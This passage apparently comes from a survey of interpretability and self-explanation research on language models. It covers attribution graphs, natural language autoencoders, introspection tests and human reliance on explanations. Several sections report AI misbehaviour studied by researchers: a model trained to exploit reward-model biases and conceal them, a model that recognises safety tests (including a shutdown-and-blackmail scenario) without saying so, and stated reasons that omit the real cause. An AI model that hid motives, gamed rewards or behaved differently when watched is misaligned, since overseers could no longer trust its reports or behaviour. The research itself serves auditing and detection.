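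In the most specific test, the researchers ran a matching sentence about Oakland to find the features for California. They then returned to the Dallas sentence, suppressed the Texas features and activated the California ones. The model answered "Sacramento", the capital of California, which should not have happened if the Texas features had played no part in the original answer. Similar swaps worked with places that are not US states, though some required a stronger intervention.

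The method can also find a judgement that doesn't appear in the model's answer. Lindsey and colleagues gave a model the case of a woman 30 weeks pregnant with pain under her right ribs, a mild headache, nausea, high blood pressure and slightly abnormal liver tests. When asked for one other symptom to check, the model suggested visual disturbances. The prompt didn't mention pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy, but features for it were active and led to the answer. Weaker features pointed to gallbladder and bile-duct disease. When the researchers suppressed the pre-eclampsia features, the model instead suggested decreased appetite, which fits those diseases. This was a textbook case, and in a less typical one the graph was much harder to interpret.

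### How a model adds 36 and 59

Claude 3.5 Haiku can also add 36 and 59 without writing out any steps. The graph for this problem shows separate routes for the rough size of the answer and for its last digit.

In the route for size, features for numbers near 36 and near 60 lead to a feature for sums near 92. In the other route, features for numbers ending in 6 and in 9 activate a feature that works like one entry in a memorised addition table, which leads to a feature for sums ending in 5. Neither result is enough to determine the answer alone, but together they give 95, the only number close to 92 that ends in 5.

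Ameisen and colleagues tested the routes by suppressing parts of them. When they suppressed the feature for a number ending in 6, the route for size was mostly unaffected, and the model confidently answered 98, the result it would get if both numbers ended in 9. By the same logic, suppressing the feature for a number ending in 9 should have given 92, but the model answered 91. The experiments therefore support the existence of two separate routes better than they support any exact account of what happens to the digits.

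The model also uses the table entry for 6 and 9 outside arithmetic problems. The entry was active when the model was predicting the year in a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal was founded in 1960, so the year for volume 36 is 1959 plus 36, or 1995. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced this entry with the one for 9 and 9, the model predicted 1998.

They then asked the model to explain briefly how it had got 95. It described the method taught in schools: add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1, and add the tens. But the graph for the answer 95 contained the same features as before. The description is correct that the last digits are added separately, but the route for size does not depend on a carried 1. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to explain sums by imitating explanations in its training text, but learned a different way of doing them as training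 adjusted its weights to produce correct answers.

The researchers selected these examples from their successes. They report that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even those graphs captured only a small part of what the model did. The graphs also don't show why attention moved information from one token to another. Some of the interventions are weaker tests than they appear, because the procedure guarantees certain changes in nearby layers. Lindsey and colleagues therefore give most weight to changes in the model's answers, such as the changes to Sacramento and 1998.

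### Turning an activation into sentences

Trained people have to interpret a new graph for each prompt. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026), Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues at Anthropic had language models write the interpretation instead. An autoencoder is a network that compresses its input and then rebuilds it from the compressed version. In a natural language autoencoder (NLA), the input is an activation and the compressed version is a short English text.

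The NLA consists of two modified copies of the model under study. The first copy, the verbalizer, receives a prompt asking it to describe an activation, with the activation inserted in place of one token. It writes four or five short passages. The second copy, the reconstructor, receives only this text and turns it back into a list of numbers. Training tries to minimise the average squared distance between the original activation h and the reconstruction ĥ:

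L = average of ‖h − ĥ‖².

The reconstructor learns by adjusting its weights to bring ĥ closer to h. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement: it writes descriptions, and training favours those that lead to better reconstructions. The researchers report the quality of the result as the fraction of variance explained,

FVE = 1 − L / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²),

where h̄ is the average activation. If always guessing the average gives an error of 1 and the NLA's error is 0.3, the FVE is 0.7. The NLAs that the researchers evaluated reached between 0.6 and 0.8.

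This objective does not reward text for being true, or even readable. When the two copies started without preparation, the verbalizer wrote nonsense, and in some early runs its text became garbled while the reconstructions improved. The researchers therefore first trained both copies on summaries by another model, Claude Opus 4.5, which they had asked to read a passage and list what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of it. This brought the FVE to 0.3 or 0.4. During the main training, a penalty kept the verbalizer close to the style it had learned.

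The verbalizer's ordinary-looking English could also have contained a hidden code. To check for one, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their parts and translated them into French. The reconstructions became only slightly worse, so most of the information was probably in the meaning of the text.

The NLA's descriptions have led to at least one confirmed discovery. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. The descriptions referred to that language long before the model switched to it, and in one case before the user had mentioned vodka. This suggested the model had learned to guess a user's native language from slight cues. The researchers searched the training data and found examples in which someone had translated the question into English but left the answer in the original language.

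In another case, a user asked the model to solve a sum with a software tool that the researchers had rigged to return 492. The model gave the correct answer, 491, without mentioning the conflict. According to the NLA, the model had worked out 491 in advance and relied on that. An attribution graph supported this account by showing that features for a number ending in 91 were already active while the model processed the question.

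### Invented details

NLA descriptions also contain false claims. For a couplet about a rabbit and a carrot, one description quoted "Wearing my white jacket", which was not in the text. For a passage about Korean historical records, another named a chronicle that the passage did not mention.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had a model check such claims against the original texts. Claims about general themes were right more often than claims about names or quotations. A claim was also more likely to be true if it appeared in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens. But false claims remained common, and their rate stayed roughly flat through training while the reconstructions improved. The researchers advise reading the descriptions for recurring themes and confirming anything important by another method.

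Readers can catch an invented quotation by looking at the prompt, but they have no such record for testing a claim about what the model intended or suspected. The accuracy checks did not cover such claims.

The method also takes a lot of compute. The verbalizer writes about 500 tokens for each activation, so applying it to every token is impractical for texts longer than about ten thousand tokens. Anthropic has released NLAs for some open models, and the interpretability site Neuronpedia hosts two of them, for Google's Gemma 3 27B and Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. In their announcement of the service, *Natural Language Autoencoders*, Lin and Chanin (2026) call invented content a significant shortcoming and ask for reliable tests that are hard to game.

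### Looking for a hidden motive

Anthropic tried the method on a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku that researchers had trained to hide a motive. They first trained it on texts about an invented Oxford study, which listed 52 supposed biases of reward models, such as a preference for recipes with chocolate. They then trained it to exploit 47 of these biases and to conceal this.

The auditor was another model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, which could question the target and use various tools. To succeed, it had to find the common cause of the odd behaviour, which was that the target had learned about reward-model biases and was exploiting them. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that an auditor with an NLA succeeded 12% to 15% of the time without access to the training data. Without an NLA, it succeeded less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools. In a typical success,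 the auditor got the target to put chocolate in a recipe, and the NLA's description of the reply mentioned known reward-model biases.

This is a clear improvement, but the auditor still failed in at least 85% of attempts. The NLA also did not significantly increase the number of odd behaviours the auditor found. When the auditor could search the texts from the first stage of training, it often found the invented study almost immediately, and the NLA gave no further improvement.

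The researchers also had an advantage that a real auditor might lack. Earlier work had shown which layer of this model represented reward-model bias, and they trained the NLA on that layer. NLAs trained on a later layer mentioned individual biases but not the idea that connected them. The NLA's training texts did not include the invented study, but both halves of the NLA began as copies of the model that had learned about it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues think training the NLA brought out this knowledge.

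### Suspecting a test without mentioning it

Safety tests are meant to show how a model will behave in ordinary use, but they can mislead if the model recognises them as tests. In one of Anthropic's tests, a model learns that an engineer plans to shut it down and is having an affair, which the model could use to blackmail him. Claude Opus 4.6 did not blackmail him, and in one transcript its written reasoning never mentioned a test. But the NLA's descriptions of its activations included the phrase "This feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me."

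To measure how common this is, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues picked 50 random tokens from each of the model's responses. They counted a response as showing awareness of a test if a separate model found signs of it in any of the 50 descriptions. That model agreed with two of the researchers on 97% of the 186 descriptions the two had graded by hand.

By this measure, Opus 4.6 showed awareness of being tested in 16% of cases in a test of whether it would take destructive actions while coding, though it never said so. The figure was 26% on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and under 1% in conversations with real users. It exceeded 5% on ten of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those ten the model never mentioned being tested.

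These percentages depend on the choice of 50 tokens and on the rule that one positive description is enough. On the blackmail test, the NLA measure was lower than the rate at which the model openly mentioned a test, because the random tokens often missed the relevant passage. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore recommend using the figures only to compare conditions.

Nobody can check directly whether a model suspected a test, so the researchers changed conditions that should affect its suspicion. They rewrote the prompts of eleven evaluations to be more realistic, for example by turning a chemistry exam question into a message from someone who had just made the compound. The measure fell or stayed the same on all eleven, although some of the differences were small enough to be chance. They also pushed the activations towards or away from a direction associated with being tested, and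 the measure rose or fell accordingly.

### Identifying a state without describing it

*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) objects to how the method scores its descriptions. A good reconstruction shows that the text contains enough information to pick out the activation, but not that the text is right about what the activation does.

They illustrate this with an invented description, which says that a state is active on words like "sorry" and "unfortunately" and that it is the model deciding to soften bad news. The list of words alone may be enough for the reconstruction. If so, deleting the claim about bad news would leave the score unchanged, and replacing it with a false claim, such as that the model is estimating the reader's social class, could leave it almost unchanged. If the added claim does change the reconstruction, the score improves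 when the reconstruction moves closer to the original, whether or not the claim is true.

An experiment by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues supports this. They deleted individual claims from descriptions and measured how much worse the reconstructions became. Deleting true claims worsened the reconstructions more than deleting false ones, and deleting false claims related to the text worsened them more than deleting unrelated false claims. Šekrst and Geld conclude that the score rewards closeness to the right topic, and that true claims do well because they are usually the closest. The experiment tested only claims about the input text, not claims about the model's purposes.

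Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used the reconstruction score, but they also tested some descriptions by changing them and observing the model. When Opus 4.6 was halfway through a couplet, the NLA indicated that it was planning to rhyme with "rabbit". The researchers changed the rabbit in the description to a mouse, changed related words to match, and passed both versions through the reconstructor. They then added the difference between the two reconstructions to the model's activations at the end of the first line. About half the time, the model finished the couplet with "mouse" or a rhyme for it.

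Another experiment makes a better case because the edit did not contain the expected answer. A user asked for an odd number, but the hidden instructions included a formula that rewarded even ones, and the model almost always gave an even number. The researchers changed "rewarded" to "penalized" in the description and pushed the activations in the corresponding direction. This made odd answers more common, and had a larger effect than a push in a random direction. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues interpret this as evidence that the NLA had captured the model's belief about the reward. However, small changes to the prompt altered how often the model chose even numbers, and the behaviour didn't appear to replicate through Anthropic's public service.

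Šekrst and Geld accept that the state affected the choice, but they do not think this makes the state a belief, since the push may have worked much like adding a statement to the prompt that even numbers were penalized. The state could also represent the task's instructions or a tendency towards certain answers.

The same gap is more serious for test awareness. Rewriting tests to be more realistic and altering the model's activations show that some internal state differs between tests and ordinary use. But a state that tracked only artificial wording or benchmark format would respond the same way. One of the descriptions counted as awareness on SWE-bench said only that the text matched that benchmark's task format. A model can recognise a familiar format without concluding anything about how it should behave.

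Anthropic advises confirming the descriptions by other means. This works well for the language switching, where the researchers could search the training data. Šekrst and Geld point out that it works worst for hidden motives and deception, which are the main reasons for building the tool. In the audit, the researchers knew the right answer because they had planted the motive.

Šekrst and Geld want descriptions to separate claims that identify a state from claims about its role, and to mark claims about its role as hypotheses until an experiment has tested them. They propose a test that uses the NLA itself, in which a researcher changes only the claim about the state's role and checks whether the reconstruction changes. If it doesn't, the score doesn't support the claim. If it does, the researcher can push the activations in the new direction and see whether the model behaves as the claim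 predicts. They compare this standard with the Dallas experiment, in which the model's answer could have disproved the explanation.

### What a model can put into words

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues raise the further possibility that a model cannot express some of its internal states in language at all. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026) uses a technique called the Jacobian lens to investigate which states a model can express.

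The lens measures how a small change in an activation would affect what the model writes, now or later in the text. For each layer, the researchers calculated

J = average of ∂h′/∂h,

where h is the activation at that layer and h′ is the activation at the final layer, at the same token or a later one. They averaged over a thousand prompts to find effects that hold in general rather than in one context. Multiplying an activation by J and applying the model's usual last step gives a score for every token in the vocabulary. The highest-scoring tokens are the words that the activation tends to make the model say, whether or not it says them this time.

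When Claude Sonnet 4.5 counted to five, for example, the lens picked up the words "halfway" and "done", which appeared in neither the prompt nor the output. On other prompts, it indicated that the model had detected a bug in code or identified a protein's function from its sequence.

Only a small set of such words was strongly active at any one time, and most of the model's internal features lay outside the set. When the researchers suppressed this set, the model could still write fluently and understand its input, but it did poorly at more complex reasoning without writing out the steps. They conclude that the states a model can report are also the ones it uses for deliberate reasoning, while much of its processing is automatic and can't be reported. The boundary is only approximate, because the lens misses concepts that take more than one token to write and its results are mostly unreadable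 in the first third of the layers.

The study also provides some of the evidence that Šekrst and Geld ask for on test awareness. During safety tests, words such as "fake" and "fictional" sometimes appeared in the lens. Removing the corresponding states from the activations could bring out harmful behaviour that the model had not otherwise shown, so in those cases the states did influence its behaviour. However, treating a scenario as fiction is not quite the same as believing that it is a test.

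If a model cannot report much of its processing, asking about its method may not reveal the steps that produced the answer. That could be why Claude 3.5 Haiku described carrying the 1, although Lindsey and colleagues did not examine the sum with this lens.

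## Asking the system to explain itself

When someone asks a language model why it gave an answer, the model generates new text the same way it generated the answer, with one forward pass per token. Researchers call this text a self-explanation. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that self-explanations are unlikely to reflect genuine introspection, because the model generates them by the same process as its predictions and has no access to information about that process.

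If the user asks a transformer "why?" in the same conversation, the activations for the earlier text are still available, and attention can carry information from them into the explanation. The explanation could therefore draw on whatever led to the answer. But the model may only imitate explanations that people have written, as Claude 3.5 Haiku seems to have done when it described adding two numbers by carrying the 1.

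### Where a stated reason can come from

Suppose a model turns down a loan application and then explains that the applicant had too much debt. It could give this explanation just from the general knowledge that lenders worry about debt, as could a person who had never seen the model at work. Nisbett and Wilson thought people's explanations of their own behaviour often come from such common-sense theories.

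The model could also have learned a fact about itself, as people learn their blood group without being able to sense it. Jan Betley and colleagues (2025) trained models on examples of risk-seeking choices, and the models then described themselves as risk-seeking, although that description appeared nowhere in the examples. Training may have taught them the description along with the behaviour.

Finally, the explanation could depend on the internal states that led to this particular refusal. An explanation based on general knowledge fails when the model refuses for a reason nobody would expect, and a remembered fact doesn't help when the model departs from its usual behavior. People most need an explanation in these cases.

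All three sources can produce the same true sentence, so an explanation's accuracy doesn't show which one produced it. Many studies therefore test the privileged-access hypothesis, which is that a model can explain itself better than another model can explain it from the same evidence about its behaviour.

### Leaving out the real cause

In 2023 Miles Turpin and colleagues showed that a model's stated reasons can omit what drove its answer. They gave models prompts containing multiple-choice examples in which the correct answer was always the first option. As *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) recounts, the models followed this pattern, but when asked to explain their answers they generally offered rationalisations and did not mention it. The researchers knew the cause because they had planted it, as Nisbett and Wilson did with the word pairs.

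This kind of test works only on models that fall for the planted cue. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) point out that newer models fall for such cues less and less, so the test detects fewer unfaithful explanations whether or not explanations have become more faithful. They quote Anthropic, which admitted in its report on Claude Sonnet 4.5 that it had no viable dedicated evaluations for the faithfulness of reasoning. Also, an explanation that omits one cause may still contain useful information about the others.

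### Predicting the model from its explanation

Mayne and colleagues instead measure how much an explanation helps someone predict what the model will do next. *Self-CTRL* (2026), which uses the same idea to train models, gives the example of a model that claims to refuse prompts if and only if they contain the word "bomb". This would be a poor policy, but an auditor could use an accurate description of it to identify when the model refuses too much or too little.

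In one of the test's questions, a model reads a short description of a patient, decides whether the patient has heart disease, and explains its decision. A second model, the observer, receives the description and the decision, along with a description of another patient who differs in one or two features. The observer predicts what the first model will decide about the other patient, once without the explanation and once with it. The researchers then run the first model on the other patient to see which predictions were right.

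The score is the share of the observer's errors that the explanation removes:

NSG = (A₁ − A₀) / (1 − A₀),

where NSG stands for normalized simulatability gain, A₀ is the observer's accuracy without the explanation and A₁ its accuracy with it. For example, observers of Google's small Gemma 3 4B were right 70.4% of the time without explanations and 81.2% with them. The gain of 10.8 points is 36.5% of the 29.6 points available. A score of 0 means the explanations didn't help, and a negative score means they made predictions worse.

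Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of cases from seven datasets, which covered subjects such as diabetes, income, employees leaving a company and moral dilemmas. Most of the cases came from real records, because artificial edits can produce patients who make no medical sense. Five different models acted as observers. The explanations improved predictions for all 18 models, with scores from 11.0% to 36.5%. The last column of the table gives the share of cases where all five observers were wrong after reading the explanation, which Mayne and colleagues call highly misleading:

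| Model | Accuracy without explanation | Accuracy with explanation | NSG | Highly misleading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 65.7% | 69.5% | 11.0% | 15.1% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 71.2% | 81.4% | 35.6% | 7.4% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 63.8% | 70.1% | 17.5% | 12.9% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 71.0% | 81.1% | 34.9% | 6.2% |
| GPT-5 nano | 69.5% | 79.5% | 32.8% | 8.4% |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.5% | 82.1% | 34.7% | 7.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 72.0% | 79.5% | 26.8% | 8.8% |
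| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.0% | 81.4% | 28.4% | 6.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 74.6% | 82.4% | 30.8% | 5.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71.6% | 79.7% | 28.4% | 7.8% |

Very small models explain themselves poorly, but beyond a modest size there is no clear trend. The subject matters more, with average scores of 42.8% on diabetes and 6.0% on the moral dilemmas, where some models' explanations made predictions worse. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car kill four men and swerving into four women. It let the car continue, citing a principle of not taking active measures when the numbers are equal, but it swerved when the researchers swapped the men and women.

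Some models answer the same question differently on different runs, and no explanation could help an observer predict these differences. But for Qwen 3 32B, a perfect observer would have scored 77.8%, so randomness accounts for only part of the shortfall.

Some of the gain came from correcting the observers' own tendency to predict changes that did not happen. Without explanations, they expected the answer to change in 17% to 39% of the cases where it stayed the same, compared with 12% to 20% with explanations. Almost any sensible explanation might have this effect by making the original answer seem well founded. Better observers also benefited less. Gemini 3 Flash improved from 79.4% to 84.2%, which removes about 23% of its errors.

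To check whether self-explanations contain anything another model could not supply, Mayne and colleagues replaced each one with an explanation from a model in a different family that had given the same answer. Self-explanations were better in every family, by between 1.7 percentage points of NSG (Gemma 3) and 4.3 (GPT-5). In the GPT-5 family, they scored 35.9% and the replacements 31.7%. The replacements therefore provided roughly nine-tenths of the benefit, so most of what the observers learned did not require special access to the model.

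A more direct test is to ask a model to rewrite the input so that its own answer would change. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) found that larger models succeed at this more often, by 12 percentage points for each doubling in size. Their edits also overlap more with the words that people pick out as reasons. General knowledge might explain both findings, because a model needs no information about its own workings to predict that changing "excellent" to "terrible" will affect its answer about a review.

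### Reporting randomly chosen weights

Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, made general knowledge useless by giving models random preferences. They invented 100 decision-makers, each with one kind of choice. Macbeth, for instance, always chose between two flats that differed in five attributes, such as floor area and ceiling height. A program drew a weight between −100 and 100 for each attribute, and Macbeth preferred whichever flat had the higher total

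w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₅x₅,

where x₁ to x₅ are the flat's attributes, rescaled to be comparable, and w₁ to w₅ are the weights. Macbeth was as likely to want low ceilings as high ones.

The researchers trained OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini on 50 choices by each decision-maker without showing them the weights. They then had the models make new choices and used these to estimate the weights the models were actually using. In separate conversations, the researchers asked the models to report their weights. The models could not see their earlier choices, so they could not work out the weights from those choices.

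The weights the models reported correlated with the weights they actually used at 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o mini. For the original models, which had not learned the preferences, the correlations were 0.10 and −0.01. A correlation of 0.54 is well above chance, but the reports account for only about 29% of the variation in the weights.

Training on correct reports for half of the decision-makers raised the correlations for the other half to 0.74 and 0.75. Plunkett and colleagues found correlations of up to about 0.80 for people reporting their own weights. Training also raised the correlations for decision-makers whose preferences the models had never learned, from 0.46 to 0.71 and from 0.40 to 0.70. General knowledge could contribute to these correlations, since a model's assumptions about which cereal Jean Valjean would like may shape both its choices and its reports.

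Memory is the remaining alternative explanation for the random preferences. Training the model to choose low ceilings may also have trained it to report a preference for them. Plunkett and colleagues accept this possibility and don't claim that the models introspect.

A model that learns to make choices doesn't automatically learn to report accurately how it makes them. In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) repeated the experiment with open Qwen3 models and tested them during training. Early on, a 32-billion-parameter model's choices already matched the intended weights closely (a correlation of 0.82), but its reports barely matched its choices (0.25). Later these correlations rose to 0.92 and 0.83, although no training example had asked for a report. Smaller models learned the choices about as well, but their reports stayed poor, and at two sizes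 tended to be the opposite of the truth.

### Training models to explain their own computations

In *Looking Inward* (2024), Felix Binder and colleagues trained pairs of models to predict how one of them would respond to a hypothetical prompt, such as what the second character of its output would be. Each model predicted its own responses better than the other model did. A model can do this by working out its response and reading off the second character. Such self-simulation uses information that an outsider lacks, but it doesn't reveal why the model would respond that way.

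Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) asked models about the computation itself in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, first released in November 2025. They obtained correct answers with existing interpretability methods and trained models to give those answers. In one task, a model had to predict what would happen to an output if researchers copied in an activation from a different prompt. In another, the prompt contained a multiple-choice question with a line such as "Hint: A", and the model had to predict how the answer would change without the hint.

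The researchers trained two models to explain Qwen3-8B. One was a copy of Qwen3-8B and the other was Llama-3.1-8B, a model of similar size from Meta. Their predictions were entirely correct in the following shares of cases:

| Model that explains Qwen3-8B | Copying an activation | Removing a hint |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, trained to explain | 64.0% | 83.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained to explain | 54.1% | 58.1% |
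| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 5.0% | 8.9% |

Training matters most, since Qwen3-8B could barely explain itself without it. After training, it also had a large advantage over Llama, especially on hints.

Li and colleagues trained several models to describe what activates the internal features of Llama-3.1-8B. A copy of that model did about as well as its predecessor, Llama-3-8B. They scored 76.2 and 77.0 out of 100, which is not a significant difference. Qwen3-8B scored 70.3, and the much larger Llama-3.1-70B reached at most 74.1. Li and colleagues think the similarity between two models' activations predicts how well one can explain the other.

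Training a model to explain its behaviour can also change that behaviour, which makes the explanations it learned out of date. For example, a model might answer A with a hint and B without it, and so learn to explain that removing the hint would change its answer to B. If training then leads it to answer B in both cases, the correct explanation is that removing the hint would change nothing. In *Introspective Coupling* (June 2026), Guo, Ruis and colleagues found that a model's explanations can still change to match its new behaviour.

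Guo and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B to minimise

error on the old explanations + λ · drift from the old behaviour,

where λ sets how strongly training holds the behaviour in place. Some drift still occurred. When the old and new behaviour called for different explanations, the model's explanation matched the new behaviour in 79% of cases involving hints. The figure was 82% for moral judgements of stories told in the first or third person, and 63% for refusals of requests from users with different stated roles. With λ at zero, the behaviour drifted further and the explanations matched the old behaviour better than the new.

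The explanations also extended to new behaviour. Guo and colleagues taught a model arbitrary answers to nonsense questions, without explanations of those answers, and it then correctly predicted the effect of removing a hint from these questions 90.5% of the time. When the training explanations came from a different model, accuracy on its own behaviour fell from 88% to 69%, but the trained model still explained itself better than it explained either source model.

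These results could save developers from producing new explanations after every round of training. But each model trained on a single kind of cue, and each question named the cue. Someone who doesn't suspect that a cue mattered wouldn't know to ask about it. A model could also answer by working out what it would say without the cue and comparing that with its actual answer.

### The case against self-knowledge

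Even without introspecting, a model may predict its own behavior better than any other model can, because it is most similar to itself. In *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025) controlled for this by comparing models with nearly identical ones.

They used pairs of sentences of which only one is grammatical. A model's own preference between sentences s₁ and s₂ is

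D = log P(s₁) − log P(s₂),

where P is the probability that the model assigns to a sentence. The researchers also asked each model which sentence was better English and measured how strongly its answer favoured s₁. If a model can introspect, its answers should match its own D more closely than the D of a twin trained from a different random starting point.

One study compared 21 open language models' answers to questions about grammar with the probabilities the models assigned to sentences. The more similar two models were, the better one's answers matched the other's probabilities, but a model's answers matched its own probabilities no better than this similarity would predict. A second experiment, on predicting the next word, gave the same result. The models judged grammar well when asked, so they had understood the question.

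*Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) reports a similar failure with temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model picks its next token. Models asked whether a text came from a high or low setting did no better than chance, and they judged their own text no more accurately than other models did.

Mayne and colleagues took their replacement explanations from other families of models, so the small advantage they found for self-explanations may also come from a model's similarity to itself. Explanations from a near-identical model would have been a stricter test. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), Jack Lindsey takes a middle position on the earlier self-prediction studies. He thinks models predict themselves better than they predict others because they have access to the abstractions they have learned, but he doesn't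 think this shows explicit awareness of their own processing.

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect? A Reality Check*, question whether models need self-knowledge to pass some tests that appear to demonstrate it. In one test, researchers compute a number from a model's activations as it reads a sentence, and label the sentence according to whether the number is high or low. They show the model labelled examples and ask it to label new sentences. If the model labels them correctly, it seems able to read its own activations.

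Singh and colleagues trained a simple probe to predict the same labels from the numbers that represent the words before they enter the first layer, and it matched or beat the model. Since activations depend on the input, anyone who can read the sentence may be able to guess the label. The researchers then changed how the labels were calculated so that they no longer matched anything meaningful in the sentences. The model's accuracy fell almost to that of always choosing the more common label.

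They found the same problem in a test of whether models can tell how strongly they hold a belief when the prompt contradicts it. A probe given only two names, such as "France" and "Rome", chose the correct one of three labels 50% of the time for Llama-3-70B, compared with 46% for the model itself. For Gemma 3 27B, the figures were 57% and 48%.

In another test, Lindsey added a concept directly to a model's activations and asked whether the model noticed an injected thought. A model can't pass this test by reading its input. Claude models sometimes noticed the injected thought. Singh and colleagues added a condition in which they left the activations alone and instead told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with the concept. Llama-3.1-70B often reported an injected thought in this condition too. When it had to choose between a manipulated prompt and manipulated activations, it did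 little better than chance, so it may have detected only that something was unusual. Singh and colleagues could not run this check on the Claude models that Lindsey tested.

The probes show that a model could pass these tests without access to its activations, but not that it lacks such access. The failure on meaningless labels is also weak evidence against access, because a model may be able to report the states that drive its decisions even if it has no use for an arbitrary pattern in its activations. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that Plunkett and colleagues' random weights rule out guessing from the input, but they object that the reports may come from stored self-knowledge.

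They also argue that privileged access is not enough for introspection. Sentiment analysis uses a model's activations as well, and nobody thinks it shows introspection. They would require the model to represent its own states as states, through a process separate from the one that produces its answers. This standard matters for theories of self-awareness, but it seems too high for explaining a loan refusal. If an explanation reliably changes whenever the cause of the refusal changes, the applicant can use it whether or not the model has such a process.

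### An experiment that would separate the two readings

The dispute is about whether a system's explanation of its answer depends on the process that produced the answer. Researchers could settle it by changing that process while keeping the input the same, then checking whether the explanation changes accordingly.

Researchers could test this with Macbeth's flats by finding the internal states that make a trained model favour low ceilings, reversing their effect, and asking the model how much weight it gives each feature. Its choices will change. Its report will also change if it draws on the states that drive those choices, but will stay the same if it relies on a description stored elsewhere. For comparison, researchers could show an unaltered copy of the model the same conversation and ask it to describe the altered model's preferences. The copy has the same general knowledge and memories,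 so if its description is equally accurate, the altered model has no special access to its own preferences.

The researchers should also use pairs of flats where the altered and unaltered models make the same choice for different reasons. A model that only simulates its choice and then generates a reason for it would give the same explanation whether or not it had been altered.

None of these studies did all of this, but two did part of it. Guo and colleagues copied activations from one prompt to another and found that changes in the model's answer correlated with changes in its explanation (0.89, compared with 0.53 for the model trained with λ at zero). However, the explanation was itself a prediction about the answer, so self-simulation would produce the same pattern.

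Atkinson and colleagues tested whether choosing and reporting use the same parts of the network. They trained 32 pairs of models that made choices about equally well, but only one model in each pair reported its weights accurately. They then measured how much each part of the newly trained parameters contributed to each task. On a scale where 1 means the two patterns of contributions are identical, the accurate models averaged 0.34 and the inaccurate ones 0.08. In the accurate models, the parts that contributed most to one task also contributed much more to the other.

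This is some of the best evidence so far that an accurate report can share a cause with the behaviour it describes. But the two groups' scores overlapped, so the measure can't be used to tell whether a particular model's report is trustworthy. An accurate model with a low score might be reporting correctly from memory. The experiment also used simple preferences over five attributes, which the researchers had chosen and could check.

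## What explanations do for the people who read them

Doctors, judges and loan officers often receive a system's output as advice and make the final decision themselves. Explanations are supposed to help them tell good advice from bad, but a faithful explanation may not help, while an unfaithful one may. Jacovi and Goldberg imagined a classifier that highlighted punctuation marks whenever it was wrong, which would help users spot its errors without showing how it reached its outputs. Many researchers therefore test explanations by their effect on people's decisions.

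### Accepting right outputs and rejecting wrong ones

Appropriate reliance means accepting a system's output when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Accepting a wrong output is overreliance, and rejecting a right one is underreliance. Researchers usually measure overreliance as the share of wrong outputs that people accept.

Average accuracy can hide changes in both. Suppose a model answers 100 yes-or-no questions and gets 80 of them right. One reader sees only the answers, and another also sees explanations. The table shows what each of them does:

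| | Model right (80 cases) | Model wrong (20 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Reader accepts | Appropriate: 64 without explanations, 70 with | Overreliance: 8 without, 14 with |
| Reader rejects | Underreliance: 16 without, 10 with | Appropriate: 12 without, 6 with |

Both readers make the right decision in 76 cases (64 + 12 without explanations, 70 + 6 with them). But the reader with explanations accepts 70% of the wrong answers, compared with 40% for the other reader, and rejects 12.5% of the right ones, compared with 20%. The explanations have made things worse if accepting a wrong answer means sending a sick patient home.

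Someone who accepted every answer without reading it would make 80 right decisions, more than either reader. When a model is more accurate than its users, anything that makes them agree with it more often tends to raise their accuracy, whether or not they understand it better. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) found in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* that this could explain many of the earlier favourable results. In one study of fake hotel reviews, people were right 51% of the time alone and 75% with the model's help, but the model alone was right 87% of the time.

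The table also doesn't show whether readers accepted an answer because of the model or would have given the same answer anyway. Most of the 22 studies reviewed in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) therefore had participants answer first, then see the advice and decide again. This lets researchers count how often people abandon a wrong answer for correct advice and how often they keep a correct answer despite wrong advice. Surveys of trust can't replace these counts, since people may trust a system simply because it agrees with them.

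### Explanations that raise acceptance either way

Bansal and colleagues wanted a test in which people would not become more accurate by blindly agreeing with the model. They recruited 1,626 people online and gave each person one of three tasks: judging whether beer reviews were positive, doing the same for book reviews, or answering logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school entrance exam. They chose the items so that the model was about as accurate as an unaided person, at 84% on the reviews and 65% on the LSAT questions.

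About 100 people took part in each condition. Some worked alone, some saw the model's answer and confidence, and the rest also saw explanations. For the reviews, LIME or one of the researchers highlighted the words that supported the verdict. For the LSAT, a researcher shortened a prep book's explanations of the right answers and wrote equally short arguments for the wrong ones.

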